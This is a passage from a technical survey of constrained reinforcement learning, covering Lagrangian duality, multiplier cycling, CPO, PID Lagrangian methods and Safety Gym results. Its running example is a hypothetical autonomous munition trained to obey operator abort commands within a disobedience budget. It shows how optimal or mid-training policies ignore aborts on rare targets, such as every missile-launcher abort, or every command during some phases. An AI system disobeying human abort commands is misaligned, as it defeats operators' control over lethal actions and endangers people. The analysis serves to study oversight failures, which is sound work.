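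The proof uses the curve of best achievable reward against budget. In the example, a budget of 2 per cent earns 0.40 and a budget of 10 per cent earns 0.80. Averaging the occupancy measures of those two policies, with weights of five eighths and three eighths, gives another possible occupancy measure, so some single policy produces it. That policy disobeys 5 per cent of commands and earns 0.55. The same averaging works between any two budgets, so the curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Given this shape, the Slater condition is enough to make the duality gap zero. The Lagrange multiplier is the curve's slope, which is 20 up to a budget of 2 per cent, 5 from there to 10 per cent, and 1 beyond that.

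Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, call the Slater condition mild in practice, because engineers usually know a policy that easily satisfies the constraint. This is fair for a 5 per cent violation budget if every abort command arrives in time to obey, since a munition that obeys every command uses none of the budget. If 6 per cent of commands arrive too late and count as violations, no policy can meet the budget.

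The theorem is less useful for training a policy, because computing D(λ) means solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each value of λ. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable for general policies. They tested the theory on a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach its goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they used an exact shortest-path solver at each value of λ, and shrank more slowly when they used a single approximate policy update instead. When they made the policy coarser by grouping squares together, the gap widened, and with very coarse grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

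Paternain and colleagues prove a second theorem for policies represented by neural networks. Let ε be the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of an ideal policy and the closest ones the network can produce. The theorem's bound on the lost reward is proportional to ε, but it also grows with the Lagrange multiplier of a stricter problem, whose budget is smaller by ε/(1 − γ) when costs are at most 1 per step. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.001, the budget shrinks by 0.1, so a budget of 0.05 would become negative. No policy can meet a negative budget, so the multiplier is infinite and the theorem no longer limits the loss.

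They also concede that most networks in use are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply. Many output only the mean and spread of a bell curve over actions. With the howitzers, the optimal policy dives 37.5 per cent of the time and turns away the rest. Such a network would have trouble with this policy because the mean of the two manoeuvres is a shallow turn that accomplishes neither.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the dynamics or can sample from them. A designer might also want the budget to hold for every wind speed or level of radio interference within some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers such problems and gives a counterexample in which a probability in the dynamics can lie anywhere between two limits and the duality gap is no longer zero. The gap is zero when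 the two limits are equal.

### What an average says about one sortie

Markov's inequality turns an average into a statement about single cases. For a cost C that is never negative,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

Suppose the munition incurs a cost of 1 for every step past the deadline, and the budget for the average cost per sortie is 0.05. By Markov's inequality, at most 5 per cent of sorties can contain a violation, and at most 0.5 per cent can run 10 or more steps past the deadline. If the cost is instead 1 for any sortie with a violation and 0 otherwise, the inequality adds nothing, because the average cost is already the probability of a violation.

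It also says little about any particular kind of sortie. If a target accounts for a share p of abort commands, a budget d limits disobedience on that target only to d/p:

| Target | Share of commands | Most disobedience a 5% budget allows | Disobedience under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 90% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Howitzer | 8% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Missile launcher | 2% | 100% | 100% |

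For launchers the budget offers no protection at all, because they are rare enough for the munition to disobey every one of those aborts. To hold disobedience on launchers to 5 per cent through the overall budget alone, the designer would have to set d at 0.001. (The rarity of abort commands themselves dilutes the budget in the same way.)

The inequality also does not assume that violations are independent. If an operator recalls twenty munitions that are diving on twenty launchers, all twenty continue their attacks under the optimal policy, although a reader might infer from the average that only one would.

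When costs build up over an episode, the average can also stay within budget while many episodes exceed it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent to drive a simulated car to a series of goals under a standard average-cost constraint. Its mean cost was slightly below the budget, but single episodes often exceeded it, and some cost more than twice the budget. This is consistent with Markov's inequality, which allows up to half of all episodes to cost at least twice the budget.

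### A budget of zero

Allowing no disobedience answers the objection about averages, at least in theory. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. A policy with an expected cost of zero therefore obeys every abort command that can arise in the model, including those against launchers, which is the standard of obedience that Carey and Everitt set. The argument does not cover the conditional budget, because its credits for commands received can make the cost negative.

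In a finite CMDP, a zero budget is mathematically easy to handle. The total cost is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if x(s, a) is zero wherever the cost is positive. The designer can delete the state-action pairs with positive cost and solve what is left as an ordinary decision problem.

A fixed multiplier also works, because a linear program with an optimal solution has optimal multipliers even without the Slater condition. In the example, any multiplier above 20 makes full obedience the best policy. A single reward can therefore produce full obedience, and Moskovitz and colleagues note this exception to the scalarization fallacy for budgets near either extreme.

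The sufficient penalty can be very large, though, because it has to exceed the most reward that the munition can gain per unit of violation probability. If holding course for one more moment is worth 0.1 in reward and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the munition miss its deadline, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000.

#### Why the usual bounds fail

No policy can have a cost below zero, so none can meet a zero budget with room to spare, and the Slater condition fails. Ding and colleagues use this condition to bound the optimal price. Their bound is the reward of the optimal policy minus that of a policy with slack, divided by the slack. With the 5 per cent budget and a fully obedient munition as the comparison, this gives 0.55/0.05 = 11, which is above the true price of 5. With a zero budget, the slack is zero and the bound is undefined. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained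 Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a simpler bound of 1 divided by the slack, which is 20 for a slack of 0.05, 1,000 for a slack of 0.001, and grows without limit as the slack approaches zero.

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020) points out that conditions other than the Slater condition can keep the optimal Lagrange multipliers bounded, but none can do so when the budget is zero. If a multiplier of 20 deters disobedience, every higher one does too, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. Ding and colleagues assume the Slater condition throughout their analysis, so their convergence guarantees do not cover a zero budget.

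Methods that try to stay within the budget during training have the same problem. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) proves that each new policy stays within the budget if the update is small enough. The permitted change in action probabilities is the unused budget divided by 2DT², where D is the largest cost per step and T is the length of the episode. For a 300-step sortie with a fully obedient starting policy, a budget of 0.05 and D equal to 1, the limit is about 3 parts in ten million per update. With a zero budget the limit is zero, so the theorem does not cover any update. A larger update might still be safe, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

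#### A multiplier that can only rise

In an appendix to *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz and colleagues give what they call a relatively informal argument about extreme budgets. With a budget of zero, the measured cost can never be below the budget, so the Lagrange multiplier never falls. Training keeps shifting weight from the task to the cost, until the problem is close to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem of minimizing the cost alone.

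This has the advantage of not making the policy swing back and forth between mission and compliance. But nothing lowers the multiplier once it has risen too far. If a few commands arrive too late for any munition to abort, they keep pushing the multiplier up, and the policy can end up giving almost no weight to its mission.

The value of D(λ) is better evidence of whether the budget can be met than a rising multiplier, which does not by itself show that meeting it is impossible. If one command in a thousand is impossible to obey, every policy loses at least 0.001λ, and D(λ) falls without limit as λ rises. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) states the general rule that no policy satisfies a limit on the probability of a violation when the dual value is unbounded. If full compliance is possible, D(λ) never falls below the reward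 of the best compliant policy, however large λ becomes. Someone training a network would have to estimate D(λ) from imperfect policies, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

#### Learned policies

A munition that steers by camera has continuous states and usually continuous actions, so the guarantee that a finite penalty is enough to prevent violations no longer applies. Suppose that, after an abort command, the munition can delay its turn by any fraction a of the time allowed. The delay earns a reward of a, because the munition gets a longer look at its target, and causes a missed deadline with probability a². With a penalty of λ for each missed deadline, the best delay is 1/(2λ). A penalty of 50 produces a delay of 0.01 and a missed deadline in one in 10,000 aborted sorties. Higher penalties shorten the delay, but no finite penalty removes it. If the munition could delay only in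 steps of 0.01, any penalty above 100 would make it turn at once.

Neural networks that choose from a list of actions usually end in a softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities and gives every action a probability above zero. If one of those actions is to continue the dive, the policy can make disobedience extremely unlikely but cannot rule it out. Engineers could remove the action from the list whenever an abort command is active, but the guarantee would then come from the removal rather than the training. The neural-network theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't provide a guarantee either, because any approximation error turns a zero budget into a negative one.

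Training must also estimate the expected cost from a limited number of sorties. If a munition disobeys one abort command in 10,000, about nine out of ten batches of 1,000 aborted sorties will contain no violation, and the multiplier will not change. A long run of sorties without a violation can set an upper bound on the disobedience rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

A designer could instead set a small positive budget, such as 0.001, which restores the Slater condition and the theorems that depend on it. The optimal policy would then use the whole budget on missile launchers, ignoring 5 per cent of the aborts involving them.

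## Why the multiplier update overshoots and cycles

With a positive budget, the constrained problem has an optimal policy and a finite price for disobedience, but training still has to find them. Lagrangian training moves towards both in small steps. At price λ, the policy's score is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs the multiplier update with a gradient step for the policy:

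π ← π + η ∇L(π, λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)).

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the score fastest, and η is the policy's step size, as α is the multiplier's. The policy update raises the score while the multiplier update lowers it. Both updates stop only at a saddle point, where no small change to the policy would raise the score and no change to the multiplier would lower it. The paper notes that progress toward this point can be slow and sensitive to the two step sizes, and that oscillation near the edge of the budget is common.

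Apart from the floor at zero, the price is α times the sum of all past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, because the controller responds to the accumulated error and ignores the current one. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied this interpretation to constrained reinforcement learning. The accumulated error is largest when the current error has just fallen to zero, so the price is highest just as the policy's disobedience comes down to its budget, and the disobedience keeps falling. Obeying more often than required would hardly be a problem for an armed force in itself, but the price falls while the policy is under budget, and a low price brings the disobedience back.

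### A munition with one decision

Suppose that every sortie contains one abort command and that p is the probability of disobeying it. Disobeying earns a reward of 1, obeying earns 0, and the budget is 0.1. The score is p − λ(p − 0.1), so the best policy has p = 0.1, and the matching price is 1, where disobeying and obeying pay the same. With both step sizes at 0.1, the updates are

p ← p + 0.1 (1 − λ), λ ← λ + 0.1 (p − 0.1),

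with p confined to the range from 0 to 1. Both updates use the old values. Training starts at p = 0.5 with a price of zero.

| Update | Probability of disobeying (p) | Price (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 29 | 0.07 | 1.97 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 143 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 159 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 175 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
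| 183 | 0.00 | 1.09 |

Disobedience rises at first because the penalty for it is almost zero. From update 6 to update 13 the munition disobeys every command. The multiplier passes 1 at update 13, but p takes another 16 updates to fall below the budget, and by then the multiplier has nearly doubled. The munition then obeys every command for 99 updates. This phase lasts so long because the multiplier falls by only 0.01 per update when p is 0, whereas it rose by 0.09 per update when p was 1.

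After that, training settles into a permanent cycle of about 64 updates. Disobedience swings between 0 and 22 per cent and the multiplier between 0.89 and 1.13, and half of the policies in each cycle exceed the budget. A designer who stopped training at update 159 would deploy a munition that ignores more than a fifth of its abort commands, while stopping 24 updates later would yield one that ignores none.

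Let x be p − 0.1 and y be λ − 1, so that the solution is at the origin. Each update adds −0.1y to x and 0.1x to y, which is a step at right angles to the line joining the current point to the solution. By Pythagoras, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + 0.1²), an increase of about 0.5 per cent. It also rotates the point about 5.7 degrees around the solution, so a full turn takes about 63 updates and increases the distance by 37 per cent. The spiral keeps widening until p reaches one of its limits.

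Lagrangian training usually updates the policy first, then uses the new policy's cost to update the multiplier. In this example, that order stops the cycle from growing but doesn't remove it. Smaller steps don't remove it either. With simultaneous updates and both step sizes at 0.01, each cycle takes about 628 updates and widens by 3 per cent.

### The missing friction

The analysis of such cycles goes back to 1988, when Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, used Lagrange multipliers to make neural networks satisfy exact constraints. Treat training as continuous motion, let x now stand for all the policy's parameters, let f be the negative of the reward and let g be the cost minus the budget. In the notation of Stooke and colleagues, where a dot marks a rate of change, the updates become

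ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g, λ̇ = α g.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + A ẋ + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy back towards the point where cost equals budget. The middle term is friction, and its strength depends on A, the combined curvature of the reward and the cost weighted by the multiplier. Platt and Barr proved convergence by tracking an energy, the sum of a motion term and a violation term. If A is positive definite, so that there is friction in every direction, and the motion stays bounded, the energy decays to zero and the policy ends up satisfying the constraint.

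In the munition example, f is −p and g is p − 0.1. Both are linear, so A is zero and the equation reduces to p̈ = −α(p − 0.1), which describes a frictionless spring. The multiplier then peaks a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) after the violation. In the table, disobedience peaks at update 159 and the multiplier at update 175, a lag of 16 updates in a 64-update cycle. Stooke and colleagues recorded the same lag in a simulated robot and described it as characteristic of badly tuned integral control.

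The updates lack damping because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, as they are in any CMDP. A neural network's parameters introduce curvature, but it may not provide damping where it is needed. If the munition's p comes from a softmax, A equals (λ − 1) times the curvature of the softmax, so A is zero at the correct multiplier, λ = 1.

When Platt and Barr used their method to decode a noisy signal, a task with a linear objective, the network oscillated without damping. They fixed this by adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which damps the oscillation without changing the solution. The PID method of Stooke and colleagues gets a similar effect by making the multiplier respond to the present violation and its trend as well as to the running total of violations. According to *SPPID* (2026), combining the running total with the present violation is equivalent to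 using the squared penalty. The exponential convergence results it cites assume a strongly convex objective, one that curves in every direction, so they do not cover the linear objective of a CMDP.

### A slow price in the proofs and a fast one in the code

Many convergence proofs avoid the oscillation by making the multiplier change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can settle while the multiplier is almost constant. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, compared this assumption with the default settings of three widely used code libraries. All three set the multiplier's step size more than 100 times larger than the policy's. OpenAI's library uses 0.05 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy. One practical reason is that a slow multiplier leaves the policy violating its constraint for a long time.

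In Baelde's linearised model, the oscillation disappears if the ratio α/η is below a²/(4c²), where a is the curvature and c measures how strongly the policy affects the cost. The munition example has no curvature, so no ratio is small enough. Updating the multiplier very slowly would only lengthen the cycle. The policy would disobey every command until the multiplier rose above 1, then obey every command until it fell below 1 again.

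Baelde also considers training conditions that vary periodically, as when a simulator alternates between day and night scenes. If only the level of the cost varies, for example because more commands arrive too late at night, the multiplier follows the moving optimum and keeps oscillating at any step size. The oscillation can be worse if the policy's effect on the cost varies. The policy update usually relies on a critic, a learned predictor of cost that lags behind the changing scenes, while the multiplier update uses counted violations. If the mismatch between the two is large enough and varies at twice the cycle's natural frequency, the oscillation resonates and grows. Using one estimate for both updates removes the resonance but shifts the resulting cost by the estimate's bias.

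### Budgets met only on average

Lagrangian methods nevertheless come with a guarantee, and for the budget its proof takes one line. Each price update adds at least α(p − 0.1) to the price, so for a price that starts at zero, summing over T updates and dividing by αT gives

average of p ≤ 0.1 + λ_T / (αT).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the average meets the budget in the limit, even if the swings don't get smaller. In the example, the average is 0.18 over the first 128 updates and about 0.11 over the first 1,000.

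Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all the policies produced in training approaches a solution. Last-iterate convergence is stronger and means that the policies themselves approach one. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that standard results in game theory guarantee average-iterate but not last-iterate convergence for ordinary gradient updates on a CMDP when those updates act on the occupancy measure.

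A designer could in principle deploy the average by storing every policy from training and having each munition draw one at random before launch. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to the memory this requires and, more seriously, that the budget then holds only on average over the draw. A munition that drew a policy from updates 6 to 13 would disobey every abort command it received. Averaging the weights of the stored networks into a single network would avoid the draw, but Moskovitz and colleagues report that this does not work for deep networks.

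Averaging several training runs can also hide the cycle, because one run's peaks can offset another's troughs. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) plots single runs for this reason.

### Regret without cancellation

Theorists measure learning by regret, a running total of how far the policies fall short of the ideal. For a cost budget, weak regret adds up J_c(π) − d over all episodes, so a very obedient policy in one episode cancels a disobedient one in another. Strong regret adds up only the positive amounts. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the earlier bounds for Lagrangian methods concerned weak regret, and they do not consider such cancellation safe in practice.

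In the munition example, strong regret grows by about 2.35 in every loop and reaches roughly 380 after 10,000 updates. The learner still looks well behaved by weak regret, which equals the multiplier divided by 0.1 and so never exceeds 20 and later stays near 10, however long training continues.

Müller and colleagues give an algorithm whose strong regret over K episodes grows only as √K, up to logarithmic factors. So at most on the order of √K/ε episodes are flown with a policy more than ε over budget, a share of the total that shrinks as K grows. Their method adds a squared penalty like Platt and Barr's and builds a statistical model of the environment as it runs.

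The theory requires finitely many states and actions, and a starting policy that the designer already knows is within budget, and by how much. A munition programmed to obey every command might qualify. The algorithm first runs this policy for a preliminary period. The theory gives a sufficient length for this period that is proportional to H⁴/γ², among other factors, where H is the number of steps per episode and γ is the unused part of the budget (not the discount factor). For a 300-step sortie with 0.05 to spare, H⁴/γ² alone is about three trillion. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, and this one is too large to help in planning a training run.

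### Optimistic updates

One way to make the last policy converge is to use an optimistic update, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This assumes that the gradient will keep changing as it just did, and it turns each step more towards the solution. In the munition example, the distance from the solution previously grew by about 0.5 per cent per update. With the optimistic update it shrinks by about the same percentage, halving roughly every 137 updates.

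Applying the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, can fail to stop the cycling. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some problems no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary update converges. The munition shows this failure in practice. When only the multiplier update is optimistic, the distance to the solution stays almost constant and the cycle continues.

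The ReLOAD paper proves that the last iterate converges when both updates are optimistic and the steps are small enough. It gives an exponential rate only under a curvature condition that the plain CMDP score does not satisfy. Müller and colleagues note that the proof covers an idealised algorithm with full knowledge of the environment, and that the practical version, ReLOAD, has only experimental support.

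### Regularised updates

The alternative is to supply the missing friction by altering the score. One alteration makes the price leak a little at each update:

λ ← (1 − ατ) λ + α (J_c(π) − d).

The leak damps the cycle but also moves the resting point. The multiplier can hold steady only if new violations replace what leaks away, so disobedience in the example settles at 0.1 + τ instead of 0.1. With equal step sizes, the leak overcomes the outward spiral only if τ is larger than the step size. Keeping the excess below 0.01 therefore requires steps smaller than 0.01, which slows learning. The same trade-off between damping, accuracy and speed recurs throughout the theory.

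The other alteration rewards the policy for randomness, measured by its entropy. This breaks the tie between obeying and disobeying at the correct price. With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the best policy at each price is unique:

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

The disobedience rate changes sharply with the multiplier. For τ = 0.01, a multiplier of 1 gives 50 per cent disobedience, 1.022 gives the intended 10 per cent, and 1.05 gives 0.7 per cent. A smaller bonus distorts the problem less but requires a more exact multiplier.

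Lu and colleagues (October 2026) use both alterations. At the end of training they hold the multiplier fixed and run the policy updates a little longer to get a single policy to deploy. On a test problem with just two actions, an existing method kept oscillating, while their basic version, which uses only the entropy bonus, settled. Their theorems bound the work needed to get within about ε of both the best reward and the budget. Tran and colleagues (September 2026) prove similar results for a learner that has to explore an unknown environment through sampled episodes.

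| Result | Information available | Work for an error of order ε |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, policy nearly re-optimised after each price change | Exact values | ε⁻² gradient evaluations |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price change | Exact values | ε⁻⁵ gradient evaluations |
| Lu and colleagues, the same from a well-prepared starting policy | Exact values | ε⁻³·⁵ gradient evaluations |
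| Tran and colleagues, reusing all past episodes | Sampled episodes | ε⁻⁶ episodes |
| Tran and colleagues, fresh episodes for each update | Sampled episodes | ε⁻¹⁰ episodes |

The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, and those for sampled episodes assume that the policy class can represent every update exactly. They still improve on earlier results. The best earlier rate for the comparable sampled setting was ε⁻¹⁴, and many earlier proofs for known environments required that an episode could start in any state, which for a munition would include one second before impact. But a budget of 0.001 requires an error well below 0.001, and when ε is 0.0001, ε⁻³·⁵ is already 10¹⁴.

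Both papers assume the Slater condition, so neither covers a zero budget. They also don't cover the neural networks that would steer a munition by camera. Their extensions to large problems use log-linear policies, which apply a softmax to weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Tran and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous actions to future work.

The error bound of Tran and colleagues depends heavily on how well the policy class can represent each update. An approximation error e leaves a permanent error of order H^(5/3) e^(1/3) / ξ^(1/3), where H is the episode length and ξ is the slack in the budget. For a 300-step sortie with a slack of 0.05 and an approximation error of one in a million, this term is about 365. The total cost of the episode can't exceed 300 when each step costs at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. The real error could be far smaller,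 and in their small synthetic problem the regularised method settled while the unregularised one kept swinging more widely.

### The policy at the end of a successful run

Even if training converges exactly, the final policy in the munition example has p = 0.1. It disobeys one abort command in ten for as long as it is in service, and a random draw in flight determines which ones. Convergence ensures that every munition carries the same policy and that none carries a policy from the wrong part of the cycle. The budget still limits only expected cost, because that is the constraint the theorems cover.

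The same holds for the earlier munition with several kinds of target and a 5 per cent budget. A small entropy bonus hardly changes its optimal policy towards missile launchers, so the converged policy still ignores almost every command to abort a strike on one.

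## Training experiments: violations before and after convergence

Most of the experimental evidence on constrained training comes from simulated robots. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a standard set of tasks for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints both during and after training. None of the tasks includes an order to stop, but they show how well algorithms keep safety violations within a set limit.

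### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing the correct buttons, and pushing a box to a target. The robot is a simple point that turns and moves, a wheeled car, or a four-legged machine, Doggo. Depending on the task, the arena contains forbidden zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects, and each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. Three tasks, three robots and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path.

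Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25, which allows an average of one unsafe step in 40. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per environment, for 10 million steps with the point and car robots and 100 million with Doggo. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are standard algorithms that keep each policy update small, and here they optimized only the reward. Their Lagrangian versions subtracted a weighted cost from the reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is a form of TRPO that recalculates the weight from scratch at every update.

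The results below are averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, with unconstrained PPO set to 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above budget | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 per cent of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost.

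With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5 per cent of PPO's reward. Both came close to the budget by doing almost nothing. A munition that never attacked would have an equally good record on abort commands, so a compliance figure means little without the mission success rate. CPO's excess cost with Doggo was 1.07 times that of PPO, which had no constraint.

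Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same average in the last column as a steady run, although they consider the unstable run clearly less desirable.

### How CPO chooses an update

The difficulty with keeping every policy within budget is that nobody knows a new policy's cost until it has run. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate it from episodes flown with the current policy. Their estimate uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to its current policy. For a current policy π_k and a candidate π,

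J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from π_k and the actions from π. The estimate is inexact because the candidate would visit different states. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, estimates of this kind have the correct value and gradient at the current policy, so they are good for small changes and get worse for large ones.

CPO therefore limits each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, must not exceed a limit δ. Within this region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within budget.

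Even that is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the curves with straight lines. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the reward, b the gradient of the cost, and H the curvature of the divergence. The update becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to J_c(π_k) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The second condition describes an ellipsoid around the current policy. The first, the linearised cost constraint, sets a flat boundary that may cut through the ellipsoid. With a single budget, a formula gives the best point in the permitted part. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions.

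Sometimes the current policy is so far over the cost budget that no step within the trust region can fix it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest.

The earlier example of a munition with one decision shows how CPO differs from Lagrangian training. The munition starts by disobeying half of its abort commands, and its budget allows it to disobey 10 per cent. If δ is 0.01, the disobedience rate p is the only parameter, and all values are exact, six recovery steps bring p down to 0.43, 0.36, 0.29, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.12. The seventh update brings p to 0.10, where it stays. Plain Lagrangian training on the same problem cycled permanently. CPO doesn't overshoot in this way because it doesn't carry an accumulated multiplier from one update to the next.

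### The bound on violation per update

Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves its original, unlinearised problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. If the policy switches from always obeying to always disobeying in even one state, ε can be about 1. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted excess is then about 1,400. The total cost of a sortie is at most 1, so the bound is true but useless. Holding the excess to 0.001 would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is so small that the policy would hardly change. Setting the discount factor for costs to 1, which kept late violations from being discounted, makes this bound infinite.

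"Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives a stricter update that penalizes each candidate policy for its distance from the current one. If the first policy satisfies the constraints, every later one does too. But when γ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the steps become very small, so the CPO algorithm uses a trust region instead.

The trust region has a further weakness when commands are rare, because δ limits the divergence averaged over all states. Suppose that one step in a thousand is a decision about an abort command, and that the current policy obeys 99.99 per cent of the time. A policy that always disobeys has a divergence from the current one of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, at those steps. If it behaves identically everywhere else, the average is 0.0092, which is inside a trust region of 0.01. One update could therefore make a munition that almost always obeyed abort commands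 disobey all of them. The cost constraint is supposed to prevent this, but violations are so rare under the current policy that a typical batch may contain none, and the cost gradient estimated from counted violations would then be zero.

### Why CPO went over budget in Safety Gym

The practical version of CPO does not meet the conditions of its theorem. It estimates averages from limited samples, approximates curves with straight lines, and inverts H only approximately. Ray and colleagues infer that these approximation errors kept CPO from fully satisfying the constraint in nearly all of the 18 environments. The Lagrangian methods also use approximations, but they enforced the budget more or less reliably.

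A plausible explanation is that the Lagrange multiplier keeps a running total of past violations, which also makes Lagrangian training cycle. Suppose the budget is 0.10, the policy is at 0.12, and every update leaves violations 0.02 higher than predicted. Each CPO update is calculated to reduce violations by 0.02 but achieves no reduction, and the next update repeats the same calculation. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising for as long as the counted violations exceed the budget, so it eventually becomes large enough to overcome a persistent error. Stooke and colleagues keep the running total in their own method because it is needed to remove steady violations.

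The Safety Gym result contradicts the original CPO experiments. In one task, a simulated point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. In another, the point and the ant collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO approximately enforced the constraint in every case, with five or ten runs per task. The Lagrangian method used for comparison usually ended within budget but often exceeded it during training. In the circle task, it kept the ant roughly within budget until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the constraint cost spiked, because the penalty that had restrained a slow ant was too small for a fast one. A munition's abort violations could spike in the same way when it gets better at hitting targets, since obeying each abort would then mean forgoing more reward.

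Fixed penalties did badly on the same task. A coefficient of 1 led to very large costs, and with a coefficient of 5 the ants never learned to earn any reward.

A safety margin may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In most of the 2017 tasks, the cost that CPO constrained also included a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This cost shaping almost completely made up for the approximation errors. Ray and colleagues left it out, and they also considered their tasks harder. Achiam worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm is an unlikely explanation.

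For abort commands, a similar margin might penalize a munition for approaching the point after which it can no longer turn away in time. That would give training a signal in many sorties that end without a violation, which matters because violations would be rare. In Safety Gym, a batch for the point or the car contains 30 episodes and, at the budget, about 750 unsafe steps. At a budget of 0.001 violations per sortie, only about one in 33 batches of 30 sorties would contain a violation.

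### PID control of the multiplier

Instead of discarding the multiplier's memory, Stooke and colleagues add two faster signals to it. Their proportional–integral–derivative (PID) rule is

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × running total + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The last term responds only to increases in cost, so it resists a rise without slowing a fall. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the ordinary multiplier update. In the one-decision munition, the ordinary simultaneous updates increased the distance from the solution by 0.5 per cent per update. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 reduces it by roughly 5 per cent per update.

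The plain method overshot or oscillated in a majority of the Safety Gym environments tested. One example was Doggo pressing buttons with cost limits between 50 and 200 per episode, where proportional control damped the oscillations and kept the reward high. In another experiment, Doggo was trained to reach goals in the more cluttered arena with a cost limit of 50, using values of K_I that spanned several orders of magnitude and four runs per setting. With proportional control, most of the oscillation fell to the noise level when K_I was above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1.

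Raising K_I in the plain method also suppressed the oscillation, but it lowered reward because the multiplier jumped between its extremes and the agent had few stable periods in which to learn its task. Measured by strong regret over all of training, PID control reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain method could not.

The derivative term removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give engineers watching a training run more time to stop it. But the limits in these experiments were loose. A limit of 200 allows an unsafe contact in one step out of five. A controller that keeps the average near 200 may not help when the budget is so low that most batches contain no violation, because the proportional and derivative terms would then have nothing to respond to.

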